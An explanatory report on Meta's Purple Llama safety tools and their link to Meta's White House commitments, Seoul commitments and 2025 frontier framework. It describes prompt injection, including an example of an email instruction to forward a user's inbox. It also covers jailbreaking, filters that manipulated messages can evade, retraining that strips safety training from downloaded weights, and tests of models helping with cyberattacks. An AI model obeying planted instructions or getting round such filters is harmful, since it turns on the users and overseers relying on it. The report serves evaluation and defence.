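# Meta's Purple Llama and the company's AI safety commitments

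## What Purple Llama is and what its tools can do

Purple Llama is a collection of free safety tools and tests for large language models, the systems that generate text in chatbots and coding assistants. Meta began the project on 7 December 2023 and named it after Llama, its family of language models. Meta made three sets of public promises about AI safety between July 2023 and April 2026, and it tied the first Purple Llama tools to the first set.

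Meta releases Llama models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine what it writes. Once a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. A company can instead host the model, keeping the weights on its own servers while users send requests over the internet. By the time Purple Llama launched, people had downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, according to Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023). The project's stated purpose was to give outside developers the means to build responsibly.

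The "purple" in the name comes from computer security, where a red team plays the attacker, a blue team defends, and a purple team does both. Meta wanted the project to cover both jobs. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023), a developer handbook released with Llama 2 that July, defines red teaming for language models as a systematic search for weaknesses using prompts that may draw out bad behaviour.

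The launch's two main parts were Llama Guard, a model that labels prompts and answers safe or unsafe, and CyberSecEval, a set of cybersecurity tests. Meta offered the tests to help address some of the risks in the White House commitments. It released them under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and Llama Guard under the Llama 2 Community License, Meta's own terms for Llama models. In its launch post, Meta named more than twenty partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Nvidia, IBM and the benchmarking group MLCommons, but did not specify what each would contribute.

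The table lists the main releases alongside the commitments. The White House commitments were eight voluntary promises by Meta and six other companies. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Meta published its framework in 2025 and replaced it in 2026.

| Date | Promises | Purple Llama releases |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | |
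| December 2023 | | Llama Guard, CyberSecEval |
| April 2024 | | Llama Guard 2, CyberSecEval 2, Code Shield |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | |
| July 2024 | | Llama Guard 3, CyberSecEval 3, Prompt Guard |
| February 2025 | 2025 framework | |
| April 2025 | | Llama Guard 4, CyberSecEval 4, Prompt Guard 2, LlamaFirewall |
| April 2026 | 2026 framework | |

### Tests and safeguards

The releases in the right-hand column serve two purposes. CyberSecEval measures a risk. In one of its tests, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, gave models the ten lines before an insecure line of code in real programs and asked them to continue. Automatic rules then checked whether each continuation contained a known weakness. On average, the models suggested vulnerable code 30% of the time. The test doesn't change the model, though a developer may retrain it or delay its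 release because of the result.

A system-level safeguard is a filter or monitor that runs around a model while people use it. Code Shield, which Meta (2024) introduced with Llama 3, complements the test above by checking the code a model proposes and catching insecure suggestions. Meta reported that Code Shield had stopped tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions from an internal coding model in the first months of 2024. Meta did not say how many suggestions the tool checked or how many false alarms it raised, so the figure is better evidence that Code Shield was used than that it was accurate.

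These safeguards also differ from safety training, which changes the model's weights so that the model itself tends to refuse harmful requests. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) calls the training "model-level" safety and the filters around the model "system-level" safety. Almost everything in Purple Llama that reduces risk, rather than measures it, is system-level.

### How Llama Guard works

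Llama Guard is a language model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) made it by further training the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion weights. Developers could already use moderation tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but each enforced a fixed policy, and none distinguished between judging a user's question and judging an AI's answer.

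For each check, the developer's software assembles a block of text with four parts:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's;
- a numbered list of harm categories, with a plain description of what belongs in each;
- the conversation;
- the format for the verdict.

Llama Guard's original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it lists the violated categories by number on a second line. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

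The software bases its one-word verdict on the probability that a message is harmful, and a developer can choose how high that probability must be before the software blocks the message. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

The training data began as prompts that people had written for an earlier Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. The researchers kept only the first message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new answers, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled the results. This produced 13,997 prompts with answers, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories are very uneven in size, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 166 on guns and illegal weapons. The weapons category also includes chemical and biological weapons, which matter a good deal in Meta's later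 frameworks.

To teach the model to judge only by the categories it is given, the researchers deleted the violated category from the list in some training examples and changed the correct label to "safe". A developer can therefore add or rewrite a category without retraining the model, and deleting a category turns off that check.

Inan and colleagues scored the filter by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect filter. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags.

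| | Meta's test, prompts | Meta's test, answers | OpenAI's moderation dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Google's Perspective | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

The two columns from Meta's own test favor Llama Guard, because it was trained on Meta's policy with labels from the same annotators and the other tools were not. OpenAI's tool has the equivalent advantage on OpenAI's dataset, where Llama Guard came close without any examples and moved ahead, to 0.872, once its prompt included a few per category. ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, is probably the fairest comparison, because none of the three tools had trained on it. Llama Guard also scored highest there, though much lower than on the other datasets. The measure also falls when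 unsafe messages are rarer, so it is better for comparing tools on one dataset than for comparing results across datasets. The paper acknowledges that the training was in English and that a cleverly written message might manipulate the filter into giving a different classification.

Later versions widened the coverage. Llama Guard 2 adopted a list of hazards from MLCommons. Llama Guard 3 works in eight languages and has 14 categories, including one for weapons of mass destruction and other indiscriminate weapons. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's technical description of the model, reports that it catches 93% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones. Llama Guard 4 can also judge several images at once. Meta released it at its LlamaCon event in April 2025, along with other security tools that Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy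 Protection*.

Meta's newest results are weaker. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe answers. Its English score was still four points higher than Llama Guard 3's, which means the older model caught about 65% on Meta's new test, compared with 93% on Meta's old one. The new test gives every category equal weight, which may explain part of the gap, but a difference that large makes it hard to rely on any single accuracy figure for these filters.

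### Who can switch the filter off

Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, filters both prompts and answers. As an example of what the filters catch, Meta described someone asking how to steal money from a boss.

Ana types her question into Meta AI. A filter on Meta's servers flags it, and she gets a refusal. If she rewords the question and it gets past the filter, another filter checks the answer before she sees it. Both filters make mistakes, and a persistent user may find one. But they run on computers that Ana does not control, and every request she sends has to pass them.

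Ben downloads the Llama 3 weights and runs the model on his own machine. Llama Guard is a separate download that Llama 3 doesn't need to run, so he never installs it, and his question goes straight to the model. The model's safety training may still make it refuse, but Ben can retrain it to answer. Two months before Purple Llama began, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that such retraining was cheap for Llama 2 and left its general abilities intact. The paper argued that developers should weigh the risk of such retraining before releasing weights.

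Ben would be breaking the rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for instance, forbids users to remove safety measures. But the ban is legal rather than technical, and Meta cannot see what he types on his own computer. Ben's position would be the same even if Llama Guard caught every harmful message instead of 69% of them.

Meta's 2023 guide makes developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own products, and its 2024 edition describes a default safety configuration that developers can change. This suggests, although Meta did not write it, that Meta cannot keep a promise about malicious users of downloadable models through a Purple Llama safeguard alone. The decisions that matter for those users come before release, when Meta can still test, change or withhold a model. The same issue applies to Muse Glimmer, a newer model whose weights Meta published in August 2026 and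 which Artificial Analysis reviewed in *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

The safeguards do help when whoever controls them has a reason to leave them on. For example, a small company might build a homework assistant on Llama and need to keep sexual content and talk of self-harm away from children. It gets a free filter, can rewrite the categories to suit a school, and can run the whole system without sending pupils' messages to an outside moderation service. Its pupils are in Ana's position, since the company hosts the model for them. Larger hosts benefit in the same way, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service lists Llama Guard 3 in its catalogue.

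### Prompt injection

That company would soon face prompt injection, a problem that the first Purple Llama release barely addressed. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will later process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong, and the planted text may not fall into any of Llama Guard's harm categories.

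The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* that the material mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and described it incorrectly. He thought prompt injection was far more important than either of the subjects that CyberSecEval tested. He guessed that Meta's researchers said so little about it because they, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it.

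Willison was right about the description. The guide calls prompt injections "attempts to circumvent content restrictions to produce particular outputs". That is close to the definition of jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to break its own rules, and the guide explains jailbreaking in nearly the same terms further down the page. The count of one mention needs a small qualification, because a version of the Llama Guard paper dated five days after Willison's post lists prompt injection among the ways to bypass the filter.

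Meta added prompt injection to its tests in CyberSecEval 2, and in July 2024 it released a safeguard called Prompt Guard. Meta's announcement, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), describes it as a small model that sorts incoming text into benign, injection and jailbreak. The announcement also corrected the definition of an injection, which is now data from an untrusted source meant to make a model carry out unintended instructions. *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), which came out with the tool, describes Prompt Guard and careful application design as a partial remedy.

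According to Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in two sizes and drops its predecessor's separate injection label, classifying text as either benign or malicious. It handles only 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so developers have to split longer documents and scan each piece. Still, a removable filter makes sense against this threat, even on a downloaded model, because the attacker is an outsider and the person running the model is the intended victim, who has good reason to keep the filter on.

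## The White House commitments of July 2023

Meta made the White House commitments alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models, with help from independent experts, for risks such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
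2. share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, through watermarks or records of a file's origin, known as provenance;
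6. publish reports on the abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety testing of major new models;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. They faced no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, called the lack of monitoring a key design flaw. The promise to publish reports was the only one that required companies to disclose much about what they had done.

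### Whether the promises covered Llama 2

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of a model more powerful than all those already released, which included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

Llama 2 fell outside that definition because Meta had released it the same week, making it one of the existing models that a new one had to surpass. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, Tim Fist pointed out that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4.

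The clause limited only some of the promises. Those on red-teaming, weight security, bug bounties, provenance and public reports apply to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The promises to share information and support safety research have no such limit, so they applied to Meta from the day it signed, whether or not its models were in scope. Purple Llama fits most easily under the research promises.

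Whether later Llama models came into scope depends on what "current" meant. If it referred to the frontier in July 2023, a later Llama model would be in scope once it surpassed GPT-4 as it then stood. If it referred to the frontier at the time of release, the model would have had to surpass every rival model available that day. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which eight more companies signed in September 2023, used a simpler test that covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model. Each new flagship Llama would have met that test, but Meta had signed the July version.

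The commitments also left Meta free to decide when to publish weights. The security promise covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and the White House added in its announcement that companies should release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre of CNAS called that line "a gaping hole", noting that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant had appeared online within a day of the release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also pointed out that the companies had not explained how they would decide to release weights. Nor had they explained how red-teaming results would affect their decisions. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, find a problem and publish the weights anyway without clearly violating the commitments.

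### Meta's own account in October 2023

Meta gave its first detailed account of the commitments before the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, when several companies published their safety policies. In *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, the UK government quoted Ian Hogarth, chair of its Frontier AI Taskforce, describing this kind of openness as a first step.

In its submission, Meta (2023) said it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected a consensus on things "we have been building into our products for years". The sentence appears four times in the document. If that is true, as it may well be, signing required Meta to change little. This makes the effect of the commitments hard to measure, since any good practice after July 2023 could simply have continued from before.

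The submission is most specific about red-teaming. Meta's employees, contractors and outside vendors had tested Llama 2 for problems such as criminal planning, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice. They had also tested whether it could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta described the findings on weapons as "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but gave no figures. It had also entered Llama 2 in a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tried to break models from several companies. The July text did not require this testing, since Llama 2 was outside its scope.

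Meta's answers on other promises were less substantial. On information sharing, it listed documents it had already published with Llama 2, including the research paper, the licence and the Responsible Use Guide. On outside reporting of flaws, it listed a GitHub page, a feedback form, an email address and its existing page for security bugs. On the weights of future frontier models, it largely repeated the White House wording in the future tense, saying it "will limit access" to staff who need it and "will have in place" a programme to detect insider threats.

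### What Meta claimed for Purple Llama

Purple Llama arrived about seven weeks later. In its technical announcement, Meta said it aimed to provide tools that would "help address some risks outlined in the White House commitments". It listed three things:

- metrics for the cybersecurity risks of language models;
- tools to measure how often models suggest insecure code;
- tools to evaluate models so as to make it harder for them to write malicious code or help with cyberattacks.

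*Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*, Meta's version for a general audience, omits the word "some" but lists the same three items, all of which concern cybersecurity. In both announcements, Meta presented Llama Guard separately and linked it to the advice in its Responsible Use Guide. Meta claimed to be helping with some of the dangers the commitments mention. It did not claim that Purple Llama fulfilled any of the commitments, which would be much harder to defend.

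The tool behind the claim was CyberSecEval. Meta's announcements link it to the White House commitments, which Bhatt and colleagues do not mention in their paper. They tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families in two ways.

To detect insecure code, the researchers used a tool with 189 rules covering 50 known kinds of weakness in eight programming languages. They asked models to continue existing code, and also to write programs from scratch using plain-English instructions based on insecure passages. Models that were better at coding tended to produce more insecure code. The 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which the researchers described as the most capable coder they had tested, avoided known weaknesses only 75% of the time. They suspected that a model that learns more from its training data also picks up more of the insecure coding practices in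 it.

When the researchers labelled 50 outputs per language by hand, they found that 96% of the outputs the detector flagged were insecure, but that it caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold across the whole test, the true average rate of insecure suggestions is about 36% (0.30 × 0.96 ÷ 0.79), higher than the 30% the paper reports.

The other test measured how readily models help with cyberattacks. Security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: an opening such as "As a researcher", a request, and a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They combined the fragments into prompts and had a Llama model rewrite them for variety. This gave 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of technique.

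Each model answered every prompt three times. Software first looked for signs of a refusal. If it found none, a Llama model explained what the answer would mean for an attack, and a Code Llama model then judged whether the answer would help an attacker. On average, the models helped with 53% of requests, though the paper also gives the figure as 52%. They helped more often when a request was ambiguous, such as finding machines on a network, than when it involved hiding from a victim's defences. The researchers checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those judged helpful were in fact helpful, but that the automatic judgement had missed 16% of the helpful answers.

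I would be careful with the 53%.

The sample prompts have the user claim to be a researcher or security tester, and some ask for a "benign" example, so a helpful answer is not always a bad one. The researchers sent only single questions and did not check whether the answers could be combined into a working attack. They also did not compare the models' answers with what an attacker could find through a search engine. The test therefore measures a model's willingness to help much better than it measures uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone who wants to do harm.

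Even so, the attack test matches the red-teaming promise reasonably well, since that promise explicitly covers the ways a system could help people find and exploit vulnerabilities. The insecure-code test fits less closely. It concerns the risk that an honest programmer receives flawed code, which the White House text does not list, although its general references to "cyber" are broad enough to include it.

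Meta published both CyberSecEval and the weights of its Llama models, so outsiders could rerun the tests without asking Meta's permission, an advantage the commitments lacked.

### The tools against all eight promises

Meta linked the tools only to cyber risks. The table compares them with every commitment. The matches are the writer's inferences from the wording of each commitment and from what the tools do.

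| Commitment | Closest Purple Llama tool | Writer's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | CyberSecEval | Tests cyber risks, but not biological or chemical weapons, self-replication or bias |
| Information sharing | None directly | Publishing tests informs everyone, but does not create a channel for sensitive warnings |
| Weight security | None | No tool protects stored weights |
| Bug bounties | None | No tool rewards people for reporting flaws |
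| Content provenance | None | Llama Guard looks for harmful content, whether a person or an AI made it |
| Public reporting | CyberSecEval | Produces results that a company can include in its reports |
| Research on societal risks | Llama Guard, CyberSecEval | Adds to published safety research, with little on bias |
| Society's greatest challenges | CyberSecEval, Code Shield | Gives some help against cyber threats |

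The gaps in the table are not necessarily failings. A company's internal security staff guard its model weights, and a free toolkit for outside developers could hardly do that. Meta worked on provenance outside Purple Llama, for example through AudioSeal, its watermark for AI-generated speech. But the gaps limit Purple Llama's value as evidence that Meta kept its commitments.

### How outside observers judged Meta

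Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to answer that question. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used these to score the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They relied only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, a month before Meta released its 2025 framework. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team then settled the rest, and blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

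The average score was 53%. Meta earned 20 of the 30 points, or 67%, level with Amazon and behind OpenAI (83%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Commitment | Meta | Average | Where Meta lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% | No evidence of tests for self-replication or tool use |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% | No evidence of non-public sharing with government |
| Weight security | 0% | 23% | No evidence on secure storage, insider threats or limits on access |
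| Outside reporting of flaws | 50% | 34% | No separate bounty, contest or prize |
| Content provenance | 100% | 92% | None |
| Public reporting | 71% | 64% | No report on bias, and no results from adversarial testing |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% | No evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% | No sustained effort to help citizens understand AI |

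A zero in this scheme means that the researchers found too little public proof that Meta kept the promise, so Meta may still have kept it. This matters most for weight security, where a company has good reasons to keep the details private. Most of the other companies also scored zero on weight security. The paper gives the average score there as 17% in one place and 23% in another.

Meta scored zero largely because its UK submission described measures it promised to take in the future. Meta also wrote there that various insider threat detection programmes already supported its computing environments. The score is strict, since this is some evidence of a working programme, but defensible, because Meta did not tie the programme to Llama's weights or describe how it worked.

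The lost points on public reporting are harder to excuse because the commitment itself was to publish. Wang and colleagues found that Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3 described its adversarial testing methods but not the results, and left out fairness and bias. Whether this was a breach again depends on the scope clause. The researchers scored each company's flagship model without first establishing that it was powerful enough to be covered.

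On the first anniversary of the commitments, Transformer published a news report titled *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company did not specifically test for it, but said that Meta did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor.

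That reply has some merit, since a model that cannot break into computers by itself would find it harder to spread. But the red-teaming promise lists self-replication separately from cyber capabilities, and a model might copy itself using access somebody had already given it. The first CyberSecEval could not have supplied the evidence anyway, because it tested single answers rather than autonomous action.

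The two assessments of Meta's bug bounties disagree less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues gave Meta half marks because it had added its language models to an existing bounty programme but had not created a new one. The White House text joins those options with "or", so Meta arguably deserved full marks for meeting the letter of the promise. Stein-Perlman's complaint was about substance. He told Transformer that the wording was so vague that even a programme excluding many problems with models would arguably comply. Meta's programme, like Google's and Microsoft's, excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone got a model to help with misuse, so Meta was not paying outsiders to find the failures that Llama Guard is meant to catch.

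For the anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review also asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied, including Meta. Wang and colleagues summarise her as finding that the companies had made progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing and public reporting. Wang and colleagues had a similar objection to Meta's account, which cited its public documents as proof of information sharing, because they gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. Meta earned most of its information-sharing points by joining the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, in May 2024, ten months after making the promise.

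The researchers cited Purple Llama's launch announcement for only one of the 20 points in Meta's total, the one for advancing AI safety research. They did not accept Meta's support for the teams behind Purple Llama, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard as proof that it had empowered its trust and safety team, which monitors risks such as bias and misinformation. The White House commitment on society's greatest challenges names cyber threats, but the researchers credited Meta under it for a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, not for its security tools. Meta might have earned the research point without Purple Llama, because the researchers also noted that the company regularly publishes other safety work.

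## The Seoul commitments and Meta's 2025 framework

Ten months after the White House announcement, Meta made a second set of promises. These covered what a company should do if it finds that a model is too dangerous, which the first set had left open. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Meta as one of sixteen organisations.

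Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The companies also agreed to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
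- set out what they would do if a model reached one;
- report publicly on how they were doing all this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information.

The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below a threshold. That is firmer than anything in the White House text. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise easily by setting them high. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice from trusted outsiders, including governments where appropriate, and "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

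The companies also reaffirmed all eight White House practices.

### How the 2025 framework works

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit. Meta (2025) cited the Seoul commitments in its opening lines and built the framework around six catastrophic outcomes. The three cyber outcomes are:

1. a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice;
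2. automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them;
3. widespread economic damage from automated, long-running scams.

The other three outcomes concern chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. In the second, highly skilled groups obtain biological weapons as harmful as the worst known agents, and in the third they develop new ones. To be included, an outcome had to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible.

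Meta then wrote "threat scenarios", which describe how someone might use a model to bring about each outcome. The scam scenario describes software that grooms victims, works across several platforms and moves the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market.

During training, Meta checks whether a model has the abilities that a scenario would require. If it does, Meta tests whether the model could enable the scenario itself. This may involve an uplift study, which compares people using the model with a control group using existing resources. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The possible results are:

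| Threshold | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release it, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release |
| High | Give significant uplift, without enabling a whole scenario | Withhold it, limit access to a core research team and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" a scenario, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | Stop development and limit access to a small number of experts |

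On paper, this is what the Seoul text called for. But much depends on the word "uniquely". *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety tests, asked whether a model would still count if another model could enable the same attack. Meta's glossary suggests it would not, because a model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The glossary also includes "existing AI models" among the control group's resources in an uplift study.

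Suppose a rival has already published a model that can guide amateurs through making a known chemical weapon. A new Llama with the same ability would add little to what those amateurs could already do, so Meta could class it as moderate risk and publish its weights. Meta could reasonably argue that withholding Llama would not take the rival's model away, but every company can make the same argument. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Under Meta's 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the test is instead whether a model would substantially contribute to a harmful outcome.

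Meta has other ways to avoid the critical threshold. It can narrow the planned deployment until the remaining risk seems manageable. If a model can carry out a scenario but Meta finds another barrier to the catastrophe, it can add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and lower the model's risk rating from critical to high. Meta also promised to protect critical models from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security is practicable.

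### Where Purple Llama comes in

CyberSecEval is the only Purple Llama tool that Meta names in the main text of the framework. Meta says it would typically test a model for cybersecurity risks once the model codes well enough, and it gives CyberSecEval as an example of an evaluation "designed for this purpose". Meta expects the appropriate tests to change and does not commit to a fixed set, so CyberSecEval is not required.

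The mitigations Meta lists are more generic. They are fine-tuning, misuse filtering and response protocols, sanctions screening and geographic limits, and staged release. Llama Guard is a misuse filter, but Meta does not name it there. People who download a model can remove its filters and retrain it, so the framework's most useful protection against them is its rule against releasing high-risk models.

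By the time Meta published the framework, CyberSecEval had reached its third version. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024) had added tests of prompt injection, misuse of attached code interpreters and the exploitation of small vulnerable programs, and found that every model was vulnerable to at least 26% of the injections. *CyberSecEval 3* came closer to measuring what an attacker could achieve with a model. Meta's researchers used it in July 2024 to study Llama 3, including the largest, 405-billion-parameter version.

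Researchers recruited 62 Meta employees for the uplift study. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a simulated attack using ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3. The researchers recorded how many phases each volunteer completed, from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges, and how long each phase took.

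With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and saved about nine minutes per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase.

The researchers concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. But results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, so the lack of statistical significance for the 22% gain is weak evidence that there was no gain. Everyone attempted the unaided attack first, so practice may have inflated the apparent benefit. Some volunteers were short of time in the second hour, and some let the model finish long answers so that observers would have a complete record, which could have hidden a benefit. The study is decent evidence against a dramatic boost within an hour, but much weaker evidence about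 how much the model would help an attacker who had a month.

The researchers also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a cyberattack by itself. They gave it control of a Linux machine and had it choose and run commands against a Windows server with known vulnerabilities, imitating the stages of a ransomware attack. In 85 runs, the model was good at finding open ports and network services. It sometimes identified a vulnerability, but every attempt to exploit one failed.

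Two other tests covered fraud and software flaws. In the first, a model tried to trick a victim, played by another language model, into a security mistake such as opening a malicious attachment. Four people rated the persuasiveness of a small sample of these conversations on a five-point scale, giving Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. In the second, models tried to exploit toy programs. Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures), but the researchers did not consider this a breakthrough.

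The study came out six months before the framework, so the matches in this table are the writer's inferences.

| Cyber outcome in the framework | Closest test in *CyberSecEval 3* | What the outcome involves beyond the test |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a corporate network | Autonomous attack on one Windows server | A whole network with best-practice defences |
| Exploitation of unknown flaws | Exploitation of toy programs | Real software, and flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
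| Large-scale scams | Phishing of simulated victims | Real people, several platforms and the movement of money |

Each test is much easier than the outcome beside it. The tests are therefore useful for clearing weak models, because a model that cannot exploit a known flaw on one server is unlikely to take over a well-defended company. They become less useful as models improve, since passing them would not show that a model had reached a threshold. The uplift study comes closest to testing the line between moderate and high risk, but it too used training exercises rather than the framework's scenarios.

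Testers need to get the best performance out of even a weak model before clearing it. The researchers did not try advanced prompting, fine-tuning or more elaborate agent software, and they acknowledged that an attacker who did might get further. Meta later said in the framework that it would prepare models for testing with the tools that a particular attacker might use. The autonomous attack test did not meet that standard, and the gap matters more for open weights, which attackers can modify for as long as they like.

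The paper recommended that companies hosting Llama in the cloud use Llama Guard 3 to detect and block requests for help with attacks. Users cannot remove the filter when the model is hosted this way.

### Thresholds without numbers

Better tests would still not have shown exactly where the thresholds lay. Meta said in one footnote to the framework that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", and in another that no fixed set of metrics could show when a model had enough of the abilities a scenario requires. Experts weigh the evidence instead, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment.

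This is candid and probably right about the state of the science in early 2025, and false precision could have been worse. But it fits poorly with the Seoul text, under which companies were expected to set thresholds that someone could check for a breach. Meta's leaders can make that assessment under the framework, but an outsider who reruns CyberSecEval and sees a high score cannot tell whether Meta should have withheld the model, because Meta never said what score would be too high.

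### What covered chemical and biological weapons

CyberSecEval has no tests for half of the framework's outcomes, and Meta did not name another tool for them. Meta promised to have red teams examine models that reached certain levels of ability in chemistry and biology, with outside experts when appropriate.

Meta had done such work before. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it said it had tested whether the largest model could help malicious people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks more than the internet could. The tests covered several stages of an attack and the effect of giving the model tools. Outside experts assisted, and specialists reviewed the model's answers. Meta reported no "meaningful uplift" but did not give the number of participants, the scores or the margin of error.

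The announcement mentions only threats from people with low or moderate skill. This matches the first of the framework's three weapons outcomes; the other two concern highly skilled groups. Meta had a good reason not to publish everything, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But Meta could have published summary results without the questions, as it did for much of its cyber work.

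Llama Guard 3 has a category for these weapons, but it does not fill the gap. The thresholds depend on how much a model's knowledge would help an attacker, and a filter cannot measure that.

### How outsiders judged the framework

The Center for AI Policy credited Meta with fulfilling its Seoul promise and welcomed its admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. Besides objecting to the word "uniquely", it mainly complained that Meta considered only misuse by people and ignored catastrophes that AI agents might cause themselves. It also objected that a model reached a threshold only if it had all the abilities needed for a threat. This objection is too harsh on the high threshold, which requires only significant uplift. It is a fairer criticism of Meta's first round of tests, in which Meta checks for the full set of abilities before testing whether a model could enable a scenario.

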